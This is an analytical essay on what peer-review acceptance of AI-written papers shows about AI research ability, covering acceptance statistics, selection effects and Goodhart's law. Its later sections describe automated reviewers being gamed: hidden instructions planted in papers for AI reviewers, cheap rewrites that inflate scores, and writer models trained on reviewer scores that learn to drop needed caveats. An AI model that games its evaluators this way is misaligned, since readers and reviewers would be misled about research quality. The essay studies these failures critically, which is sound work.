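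An AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, would have changed few minds in either group, because many already expected it by 2027. Yet Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* resolves on such a result, a RE-Bench score above 1.27. That score would show much less than the title suggests, and the questions about AI authors have the same fault.

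METR's main conditions did not include peer-review acceptance. The condition about month-long projects comes closest, since a conference paper often takes at least that long. But it concerns how well AI does the research compared with people, not whether reviewers approve of the write-up.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% by the end of 2027. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has both good information and a commercial interest. He does not use accepted papers as evidence. His case rests mostly on tests of engineering:

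- On SWE-Bench, which consists of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.
- The length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.
- On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.
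- When Anthropic asked its models to speed up a small training program, the average gain rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Clark also cites results on rerunning published research (CORE-Bench), fine-tuning small models (PostTrainBench) and writing efficient code for AI chips. He acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws, but relies on their results all pointing in the same direction.

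The argument depends on Clark's view that AI research advances mainly by making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, AI could automate most of the work without having any radical ideas. He is not certain, and he does not expect full automation by 2027 because it may require creativity.

Clark looks for signs of creativity in mathematics, though accepted papers would also seem relevant, because conference reviewers assess originality and his engineering benchmarks do not. In one project he describes, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. That was thin evidence in May. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later is much stronger evidence, and probably bears more on Clark's doubt than any number of workshop papers could.

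The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, also leaves acceptance out of the forecasting model it updated in 2026. The model predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates the date in three ways, using the length of task that AI can complete, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It gives uplift the most weight.

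The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. One of the group's forecasters put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On those figures, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result is sensitive to the inputs, which come largely from surveys of AI companies' staff and the forecasters' own judgement. If current uplift were only 1.2, the same calculation would give almost 33 months.

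These figures concern coding. For the later stages of automation, the model has separate settings for "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. One forecaster raised his settings after seeing early results from a test of AI models on research tasks with checkable answers, and the same results influenced another's first estimates. Accepted papers could in principle inform these settings too, but where people picked the ideas and drafts, as Sakana AI's team did, acceptance partly reflects those people's taste.

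## How much does one acceptance tell us about a system?

An acceptance is evidence of research ability even when people helped choose the ideas and drafts. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often reviewers accept good papers than bad ones. Conferences rarely measure this, but NeurIPS has tried twice, and the results allow a rough calculation.

### The likelihood ratio of an acceptance

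The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the hypothesis is that a paper is good, and the evidence is that a venue accepted it, then:

*likelihood ratio = chance of acceptance if the paper is good ÷ chance of acceptance if it is not*

Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 means good and bad papers get in at the same rate, so the odds don't change. A ratio of 10 raises the odds to 2.5, a probability of 71%.

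Nobody has a list of which papers are good, so NeurIPS compared committees with each other. In 2021, it picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two committees, which did not know about the experiment (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration. Authors then withdrew 118, leaving 764.

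| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

Lu and colleagues use this experiment as the human benchmark for their automated reviewer, in effect treating one committee's decisions as correct and testing the other's against them. The second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted, so its false negative rate (the share of good papers it rejected) was 0.52. It also accepted 17% of the papers the first had rejected, so its false positive rate was 0.17. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is therefore 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8.

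Suppose a forecaster gives an AI system's paper a 20% chance of being good before any reviews are in. An acceptance raises that chance to about 41%. Out of 100 such papers, 20 are good, and the committee accepts about 10 of them. It also accepts about 14 of the other 80, so fewer than half of the accepted papers are good.

Other data give similar ratios. Beygelzimer and colleagues count withdrawn papers as not accepted, and their percentages imply a ratio of 3.3. NeurIPS ran a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, and the results for 166 papers in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* imply about 2.9. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses nine years of ICLR scores to simulate a second committee's decisions. Its figures for 2025, with four reviewers per paper, imply a ratio of about 3.5, but the method overstated agreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

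Many reviewers now use language models, which could have changed the ratio since 2021. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, in which allowing reviewers limited use of these models made almost no difference to the share of papers accepted (26.5%, against 27.0% under a ban). The trial compared policies rather than the decisions of two committees reading the same paper, so it doesn't show whether decisions have become more or less consistent.

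A more prestigious acceptance is not necessarily stronger evidence. Of the 48 recommendations for a "spotlight", a distinction for the better papers among those accepted, 26 went to papers that the other committee rejected. In this small sample, spotlight papers were no more likely than other accepted papers to be accepted by the other committee.

### What "good" means in this calculation

The calculation defines a good paper as one that another committee would accept. This makes the ratio too low in one respect, because the second committee's decisions are as noisy as the first's. An alternative is to assume that each paper has an underlying quality, which each committee judges with some random error. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the 2021 results imply a ratio of about 4.5 for a paper being in the top quarter by underlying quality. An acceptance would then raise the probability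 of this from 20% to a little over 50%. This figure is better for readers who trust reviewers' collective judgement but think a single committee's decision depends partly on chance.

Neither figure measures how often accepted papers are correct. Two committees can agree on a paper because both missed the same mistake, and reviewers often miss mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and about one in six found none.

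When Yamada and colleagues examined the code behind Sakana AI's accepted workshop paper, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set, which could seriously undermine the results. The workshop's reviewers had generally praised the paper for its clear analysis. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 also chose a confidence level indicating that they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The developers published all of this themselves and still considered the paper a borderline accept for a workshop.

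So the 41% probability applies to a fairly modest claim. To estimate the probability that the paper's findings are true, we need separate evidence about how often reviewers catch errors, and the evidence above suggests that an acceptance should change that probability less.

### The automated reviewer's acceptances

An acceptance by Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer is even weaker evidence. On ICLR papers from 2025, the reviewer accepted 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. The ratio of these rates is about 1.6, which raises a 20% probability to only 29%.

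The automated reviewer's rejections are more useful. Their likelihood ratio is 0.17/0.48, or 0.35, which lowers a prior probability of 20% to about 8%. A rejection by a human committee lowers it only to about 14%, because human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept. An automated reviewer of this kind is better suited to discarding weak drafts than to certifying good ones.

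This is consistent with the automated reviewer having the same balanced accuracy as people, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of error. The human committee mostly erred by rejecting good papers, and the automated reviewer by accepting bad ones, so an acceptance from the committee can be much stronger evidence that a paper is good.

Lu and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer beats people on the F1 score, by 0.67 to 0.49. This score combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers that get accepted, and it tends to be higher when more of the test papers are good. The automated reviewer was tested on ICLR papers, about 44% of which had been accepted, while the human score comes from the NeurIPS experiment, where about 26% were accepted. A program that accepted every ICLR paper without reading it would score 0.61, so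 beating 0.49 on those papers takes no skill. Lu and colleagues warn that the two sets of papers differ and that the comparison is not exact.

The ratio also depends heavily on how the developers set up the reviewer. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues report what happened when they changed the instructions to the same language model:

| Instructions | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
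|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| With a positive instruction added | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| With a negative instruction added | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 3.3 |

The error margins are wide (roughly 0.1 on most of the rates), so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the negative instruction made an acceptance considerably more informative while barely changing balanced accuracy. An acceptance from an automated reviewer is hard to interpret without that reviewer's error rates on papers whose accept or reject decisions are already known.

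### Attempts that nobody hears about

All of these figures assume a single submission. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), a study from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and others, points out that generating papers is cheap. A developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

In the simplest case, a system's papers are either all good or all not good, in the sense used above. The developer submits several and announces a success if at least one is accepted. With five independent attempts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%, if the papers are good, and 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%, if they are not. The ratio of these two chances is about 1.6, down from 2.8 for a single submission.

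| Submissions | At least one accepted, if papers are good | At least one accepted, if not | Likelihood ratio | A 20% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 17% | 2.8 | 41% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 5 | 96% | 61% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 84% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.0 | 20% |

After 20 hidden attempts, an announced acceptance is worth almost nothing, because a bad system would almost certainly have had one too.

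The same arithmetic applies when researchers send a single paper to one conference after another until one accepts it, as they often do. But if a system's papers vary independently in quality and each goes to only one venue, an acceptance raises the probability that the accepted paper is good to 41%, no matter how many others failed. The hidden failures still matter for claims about the system, which are the claims developers and forecasters mostly care about.

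Sakana AI largely avoided this problem by reporting all three of its submissions and trying no other venue. But with full reporting, the two rejections also count as evidence. If the workshop had been as discriminating as NeurIPS, one acceptance and two rejections would have a combined ratio of 2.8 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the system's papers were generally good.

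Full reporting can also help a developer. If all three of a system's submissions to a venue like NeurIPS were accepted, the likelihood ratio would be about 22, enough to raise a 20% probability to 85%. Peer review is noisy, but evidence from independent acceptances accumulates quickly when rejections are reported too.

### Lenient venues

Acceptance by a venue that accepts most weak papers cannot be strong evidence that a paper is good, even if the venue accepts every good one. A good paper's chance of acceptance is at most 1, so the ratio of that chance to a weak paper's chance cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of weak papers that the venue accepts. This limit is about 5.9 (1/0.17) for NeurIPS in 2021 and about 1.7 for a venue that accepts 60% of weak papers.

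The ICBINB workshop accepted 70% of submissions, but nobody has measured how many weak papers it let in. If a fifth of the submissions were good and the workshop accepted all of them, it must also have accepted 62.5% of the weak ones, so a good paper would have been at most 1.6 times as likely to be accepted as a weak one. If half were good, the limit would be 2.5. The real ratio is probably lower, because some good papers get rejected too. Either way, an acceptance there is weaker evidence than one at a main conference.

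The limit also applies to the Tiny Papers track, which accepted papers by Carl even though, according to Lu and colleagues, reviewers had on average recommended rejecting them. Readers can check this for two of the papers, because Sakana AI linked to their published reviews. Accepting papers against reviewers' advice is reasonable for a track that aims to be inclusive, but those acceptances provide little evidence about the systems that submit to it.

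### How little three or four papers can show

Acceptance rates from so few submissions tell us very little about a system. If each submission has the same chance of success, one acceptance in three gives an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%, which is consistent with a system that almost never writes an acceptable paper or one that nearly always does. Three acceptances in four give an interval from about 19% to 99%, and Zochi's one acceptance from one submission gives 2.5% to 100%.

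These intervals overlap too much to rank the systems from the announced results, even before accounting for differences between venues. Narrowing the intervals would require submitting more papers, which would take up more of reviewers' time.

The intervals describe the chance of acceptance for papers that people had picked as the best. A typical paper by the same system presumably has a lower chance, perhaps much lower.

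### From one paper to the system behind it

For the accepted paper, Sakana AI's team chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Across all three submissions, they started with 161 ideas and chose from 37 write-ups. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues had described two batches of about 20 ideas each, about a quarter of the number in the later account.

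Selecting the best of 24 write-ups makes it hard to tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. If a system writes one good draft in 20, there is a 71% chance that at least one of 24 independent drafts is good, and a capable researcher will probably find it. For a system that writes good drafts half the time, the chance is nearly 100%, but one acceptance is not enough to tell the two systems apart. The 24 real write-ups were not independent, since they all came from the same idea, but the example shows why acceptance of the best draft is weak evidence about the quality of the typical one.

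Yamada and colleagues wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and they explicitly left measuring its success rate for future work. They compared the selection of papers to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor's judgement is part of how a research group produces good papers, and here people supplied that judgement.

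People also helped before there were any drafts. They checked whether ideas were realistic for current language models and dropped experiments whose design did not match the hypothesis. For the paper on detecting crop pests, they changed the system's instructions to favour real-world topics and chose a dataset themselves, because such data often needs preparation by hand. Although this help did not include writing the paper, deciding what is feasible and noticing that an experiment doesn't test its hypothesis are research skills. If people supplied them, an acceptance is no evidence that the system has them.

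Zochi had more human help. Lu and colleagues report that people steered the system's experiments and made its figures, whereas Kirgis and colleagues describe the human role as limited to preparing the manuscript. This difference greatly affects what Zochi's acceptance shows, because steering experiments is much closer to doing the research than preparing a manuscript is.

The workshop's theme was another advantage, because a workshop on negative results suits a system whose ideas often fail. The AI Scientist also received the theme as a prompt, and its instructions for writing papers included guidance for such a workshop.

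A system that gets a paper accepted about a method that failed has not shown that it can find one that works, and automated research would need many working methods. Sakana AI defended its choice of workshop by saying that the workshop covered a wide range of topics and that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. Both points are reasonable, and a convincing negative result can be hard to produce, since the author has to show that the idea failed and not just the code. But the value of negative results to science is separate from how much an acceptance tells us about the system.

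### When a first success is enough

Developers can reply that they only set out to show that an AI system could get a paper through peer review. One success is enough to show that, based on the likelihood ratio.

The false positive rate of 0.17 is an average over all the papers that one committee rejected, and many of those were near misses. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed committee members about papers on which the committees had split, and in 48% of responses the member called the paper borderline and reported no real disagreement. A paper without a coherent question or a working experiment would have a much smaller chance of acceptance than 17%. If that chance were 1%, and a competent paper had a 50% chance, the competent paper would be 50 times as likely to be accepted. Even a workshop acceptance is strong evidence against the hypothesis that AI systems can produce only nonsense.

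Hidden submissions also weaken the evidence less here. A paper with a 1% chance of acceptance will eventually get in if it is submitted often enough, but five attempts would still leave a ratio of about 20.

A first acceptance matters most to people who seriously doubted that an AI system could achieve one. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance to "no current system can do this" should have changed their mind after Sakana AI's result, and probably should also have expected harder tasks to be achieved sooner. A first success in a field where no AI system has had one, such as a laboratory science, would matter in the same way.

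That doubt is already gone for machine learning workshops, so another acceptance of the same kind has none left to remove. Forecasters now need to know how often systems produce good papers, how good those papers are, and how much help the systems need. The ratios of two or three apply to those questions.

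## What happens when reviewer approval becomes the goal?

The likelihood ratios of about three come from committees in 2014 and 2021, when people wrote nearly all the submissions. Those authors wanted acceptance too, so the ratios already reflect a good deal of salesmanship. An AI scientist system can pursue approval much harder, because it can practise on a simulated reviewer. By Goodhart's law, acceptance should then reveal less about the research. The law is vague about how this happens, and some ways are much more damaging than others.

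### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can diverge from what it is meant to measure. All four can occur in paper writing.

The regressional version of Goodhart's law can occur without any bad behaviour. A reviewer's score depends partly on the paper's quality and partly on luck, so the highest-scoring draft tends to be a lucky one. If quality and luck contribute equally to the differences between the scores of a system's drafts, a draft that scores two points above average can be expected to be only one point above average in quality. It is still the best choice, but its score overstates its quality.

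In the extremal version of Goodhart's law, a measure works in the ordinary range and fails far outside it. Among papers by human authors, a large number of ablations is usually a sign of care, because somebody had to spend time on each one. An AI system can run forty overnight, so the number mostly reflects its computing budget.

The causal version arises when authors copy a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) examined 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL's conferences. The accepted papers clustered around 7,500 words, while the rejected ones were spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000. Padding a 5,000-word paper to the typical accepted length would not improve the research.

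In the adversarial version, someone with other goals learns how the measure works and exploits it. Baumann and colleagues note that some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to be positive. Most conferences forbid this and reject the paper if they notice it.

A fresh reviewer is a good remedy for the regressional problem, because a draft that got lucky with one reviewer will probably not get lucky with another. But a new reviewer who likes the same things as the first does little to help with the other three problems. The damage therefore depends on how much reviewers' tastes overlap and how hard a system optimizes for those tastes.

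### Where approval enters a system

The mildest way to use a reviewer's approval is to pick the finished draft that the reviewer scores highest. The gain is limited because the result can't be better than the best draft the system has already written. The winning score can still overstate that draft's quality. If a system wrote 24 equally good drafts, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average through luck alone.

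Revision increases the pressure toward reviewer approval because each review identifies what to change. Google's ScientistTwo works this way, and Nam and colleagues call its final manuscripts "thoroughly validated". That is partly fair, because the system can run new experiments to answer an objection. But a simulated reviewer may accept a well-placed paragraph as readily as a new experiment, and nothing in the revision loop favors the experiment.

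Reviewer approval becomes the goal most fully when it is used to train the system. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, a 2025 project whose developers trained one model, CycleReviewer, to imitate human reviewers' scores, then used its scores as the reward for training another, CycleResearcher, to write papers. Training can build a trick that raises scores into everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a trick found during revision helps only that draft. The low-scoring attempts also become part of the training run, where nobody would think to count them as failed papers.

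Later work from the same line of research, such as ReviewRL, used similar training to improve the reviewer. But training a writer on review scores is still an obvious thing to try, because ICLR alone produced more than 75,000 public reviews in 2026.

### What automated reviewers reward

Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random and gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI-written review. The model rewrote the paper in one pass, without new experiments or human oversight, for about 25 cents. They call this "paper laundering". They tried four sets of instructions (one told the model to try to manipulate the reviewer), two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for 24 conditions in total.

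After rewriting, papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and more papers gained than lost with every reviewing model. For comparison, human reviewers' scores at ICLR in 2025 rose by 0.36 points during the discussion period. The rewritten papers also became more alike in wording and content.

It is debatable whether the rewriting was purely cosmetic. Baumann and colleagues found that it mostly added words of caution and emphasis, and that the more substantial edits were mainly interpretations that the experiments did not support. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the instructions did not rule out substantial changes. Some of the rewritten papers were probably also clearer, and reviewers are right to reward clarity. But a reviewer that scores a paper higher after unsupported interpretations are added has made a mistake, even if the prose improved.

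Hatzel and colleagues then ran a slower version of the process on their 984 papers. A model reviewed each paper and edited it in response, repeating this ten times. In one setting it could make only superficial edits, and in another it could do whatever would win acceptance. They report that this worked in specific scenarios, with scores rising for 36% of the papers. The same model served as reviewer and editor, which should have made gaming easy. Baumann and colleagues' claim that AI reviewers are "trivially gameable" therefore looks too strong as a general rule, although a method that costs almost nothing can be worth trying even if it sometimes fails.

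Automated reviewers favor confident wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model write a more confident and a less confident version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. Their checks suggested that the scientific content stayed nearly the same. Six AI reviewers consistently favored the confident versions. Changing how much the papers sounded like a native English speaker's work had a much smaller effect, which varied between reviewers.

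The low-confidence versions were rather extreme, however, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Part of the result may therefore be a penalty for tiresome hedging, and a reader could reasonably take a heavily hedged claim to be weaker. Either way, a system that aims to satisfy these reviewers has reason to remove caveats that human readers need, especially in a paper that no person has checked.

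Automated reviewers have accepted papers with entirely fabricated results, according to research cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a panel of models is a weak defence

A conference could try to prevent gaming by using several different models as reviewers, so that a trick that works on one fails on the rest. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested how independent such a panel would be. They had up to eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with the human reviews, rebuttals, discussions and decisions.

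Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers agreed with each other. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors, and all eight models together missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Correlated errors limit how much adding reviewers helps. If *n* reviewers are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as good as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and a thousand to only about 3.3.

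Baumann and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. In their simulation, AI reviewers were no worse than people at matching a human score. Their scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores, while human reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at 0.14 to 0.18 in the ICLR data. But the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, so they also agreed on something beyond what they shared with human reviewers, and a system can optimize for that.

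As the models read each other's reviews during discussion, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. In the last stage, nine models each acted as the area chair. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when given the human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, but none both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

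These results measure agreement with people, who are often wrong themselves. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models found. A panel of models could in principle disagree with a conference because the panel was right. The models' shared errors still matter, though, because a draft tuned to win one model's approval has a good chance of winning the others' approval too.

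### The thinner evidence about human reviewers

None of these experiments tested rewritten papers on human reviewers. Developers can't easily train a system on human reviews, because a conference returns only a handful of scores per paper after several months. They therefore train it on a substitute, and what the system learns is useful only to the extent that human reviewers would give similar scores.

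So far, human reviewers seem harder to please than automated ones. The developers of *FARS*, an automated research system, had its papers scored by an automated reviewer, which gave an average of 5.00, and by human experts, who gave an average of 3.23. *MLReplicate* (2026) sent 37 papers by several AI scientist systems through the automated review process of a conference for AI authors, then asked experienced machine learning reviewers to assess them. The human reviewers were "markedly more critical". Neither comparison shows that people are immune to gaming. Some of the gap may come from automated reviewers being lenient in general, and some could be prejudice if the experts knew that AI had written the papers.

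*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study of real conference reviews in which people rated weak papers lower when they contained detectable AI text, but did not penalize strong papers for it. AI reviewers, in contrast, tend to rate AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. If both findings hold up, a system tuned only on AI reviewers could learn habits that lower its scores from human reviewers. The finding about human reviewers is a correlation, however, and authors who leave obvious machine text in a weak paper may have been careless in other ways.

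Macharla Vasu and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which the quality of the English and the style of writing influenced human reviewers too. Baumann and colleagues don't deny this, but argue that human reviewers have different blind spots, so their errors partly cancel, and a trick that works on one reviewer may not work on the next. This is a good argument as long as reviewers form their opinions separately.

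Reviewers may be judging papers less independently than before. A detector classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, which is almost one review per paper on average. A system that has learned to win approval from AI reviewers has therefore already learned to win it from part of a typical human committee. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper now make more of the same points. This overlap also grew among reviews that showed no sign of AI writing, so AI-written reviews don't explain all of the change.

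Human review scores still carry more weight than AI scores in acceptance decisions. Baumann and colleagues compared how well the average human and AI scores separated accepted from rejected papers, using 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both kinds of review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human average ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI average. Area chairs may have ignored reviews that looked machine-written, which would produce such a gap even if the AI reviews were just as good. Either way, authors still had to convince people to get a paper into ICLR 2026.

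### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

All of this concerns one system and a fixed set of reviewers. Over several years, reviewers will adapt to the papers they receive, and authors will respond to those changes. Liu and colleagues study this with evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually switch to whatever works better for them.

In this model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which is designed around what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory research, which pursues a contribution whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment, which means understanding the argument and checking the important claims, and proxy assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of merit such as polish, a familiar structure or an automated score. People and AI systems can both do either kind of research or assessment.

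What pays best for each group depends on what the other group is doing:

*authors' gain from acceptance-oriented work = α + β × share of reviews done by proxy*

*reviewers' gain from proxy assessment = γ + κ × share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work*

When every review is careful, α is an author's gain from writing an acceptance-oriented paper instead of an exploratory one. It equals the savings from producing a paper that takes fewer resources, minus any loss in the chance of acceptance. β measures how much proxy reviewing improves the prospects of acceptance-oriented papers compared with exploratory ones. For reviewers, γ is the time saved by cutting corners, minus the value they place on getting the decision right. κ measures the extra work that acceptance-oriented papers create for reviewers, which makes cutting corners more tempting.

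Suppose α and γ are negative, so that honest work is the better choice when everyone else is doing it, and β and κ are positive and large enough to reverse this when nobody else is. Authors then prefer acceptance-oriented work once the share of proxy reviews exceeds a threshold of −α/β, and reviewers prefer proxies once the share of acceptance-oriented authors exceeds −γ/κ.

This produces two stable outcomes. If both shares are below their thresholds, they keep falling until almost everyone explores and reviews carefully. If both are above, they keep rising. The second outcome can persist even if nobody wants it, because hurried reviewers will reject the work of a single author who goes back to exploring, and a single careful reviewer will spend evenings checking papers that weren't worth the time.

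Making papers easier to produce can move a field from one outcome to the other. In an example with invented numbers, α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5, half of the authors are acceptance-oriented, and reviewers judge 30% of papers by proxy. AI then makes acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce, which raises α to −0.1 and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After papers become cheaper |
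|---|---|---|
| Authors' threshold (share of proxy reviews) | 40% | 20% |
| Reviewers' threshold (share of acceptance-oriented authors) | 60% | 60% |
| Authors' gain from acceptance-oriented work | −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05 | −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05 |
| Reviewers' gain from proxy assessment | −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05 |
| Where the field ends up | Careful review, exploratory work | Proxy review, acceptance-oriented work |

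Before the change, both gains are negative and the field moves towards careful review. Afterwards, authors start switching to acceptance-oriented work while reviewers are still becoming more careful, so the outcome depends on how fast each group adapts. If both adapt at the same speed, the share of acceptance-oriented authors passes 60% before proxy reviewing has fallen to 20%, and from then on both rise. If reviewers adapt twice as fast as authors, proxy reviewing reaches 20% first and the field stays careful.

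Liu and colleagues also calculate what it would take to escape this situation. A conference could pay outside experts to assess a random share of submissions carefully and let their verdict decide. In the example, the experts would need to assess more than 60% of submissions before papers became easier to produce, and more than 80% afterwards. Alternatively, the conference could reward careful reviewers. A reward greater than γ + κ, or 0.2 in the example, is enough both before and after the change because it acts on reviewers, whose incentives stay the same. Temporary support can also be enough if it lasts until careful review and exploratory work sustain each other.

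In one example from Liu and colleagues, acceptance is equally common in both outcomes, but accepted work is worth 40% less in the proxy outcome, so a forecaster who counted acceptances would see no difference. This loss comes from assuming that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper 0.6. When Liu and colleagues raise the second figure to 1.2, the proxy outcome becomes the better one. The model explains how a bad state could persist, but it does not show whether any real field is in that state or heading there.

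The weakest point is that nobody has measured β or κ. If proxy reviewing doesn't favour acceptance-oriented papers, or such papers don't add to reviewers' load, the trap disappears. The ICML trial gives some reason to doubt that β is large, since letting reviewers use language models hardly changed the overall acceptance rate, although the overall rate reveals little about which papers got in. There is also some evidence against a large κ. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, but the committee tripled to 28,000 members, so the load per person fell. These figures don't show whether the new members reviewed as well as the experienced ones.

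### Signs of change at the venues

AI-generated writing has clearly reached conferences. NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write their papers substantially themselves for its position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field instead of experiments. The organisers then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. It flagged 273 of 969 papers (28%) as AI-written throughout, compared with 8% of the previous year's submissions.

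Pangram divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags those that probably contain AI-generated text. A score of 100% means it flagged every passage, but a flagged passage can still include human sentences. When the organisers repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, only about 2% of papers scored 100%, though 13% scored at least 90%. They rejected 178 papers outright and, for another 123, asked for proof that the authors had done the intellectual work.

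Position papers are easy for a language model to write because they need no experiments. The same organisers checked samples from the NeurIPS track on datasets and evaluation, where authors do have to produce something, and found that the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026. Most of this increase probably comes from researchers who had a chatbot write up their own ideas, and little of it from AI scientist systems. Either way, reviewers can no longer take a well-written paper as a sign that the author spent weeks thinking about it.

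arXiv, the website where researchers in many fields post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 2026 and described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October in spite of the cap, to 42,152. No reviewer has to approve a paper on arXiv, so the numbers show only how much more there is to read, and some of those papers will go on to conferences.

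### Does an acceptance keep its meaning?

The meaning of an acceptance probably changes from year to year. Conferences have limited room, so each paper competes with that year's other submissions. If AI helps everyone do better research, a paper that got in last year might be rejected next year, and an acceptance becomes more impressive. But an acceptance becomes less informative if AI mainly helps weak papers look strong. Both are probably happening, and we can't tell from the acceptance rate which effect is larger.

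Even a modest rise in the share of weak papers accepted would make acceptance weaker evidence of quality. Suppose better presentation raised that share from the 17% measured in 2021 to a hypothetical 24%, while the committee still accepted 48% of good papers. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.8 to 2, and an acceptance would raise the probability that a paper is good from 20% to only 33%, instead of 41%.

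Automated approval is even less stable, because the reviewer changes whenever its developer releases a new model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces this drift by giving the same ICLR 2027 submissions to 20 models, several of them successive versions from one company. A system whose score rises from one year to the next may have improved, or it may have been scored by a more lenient model. Developers can solve this problem simply by rerunning an old model on new papers, which isn't possible with the 2021 committee.

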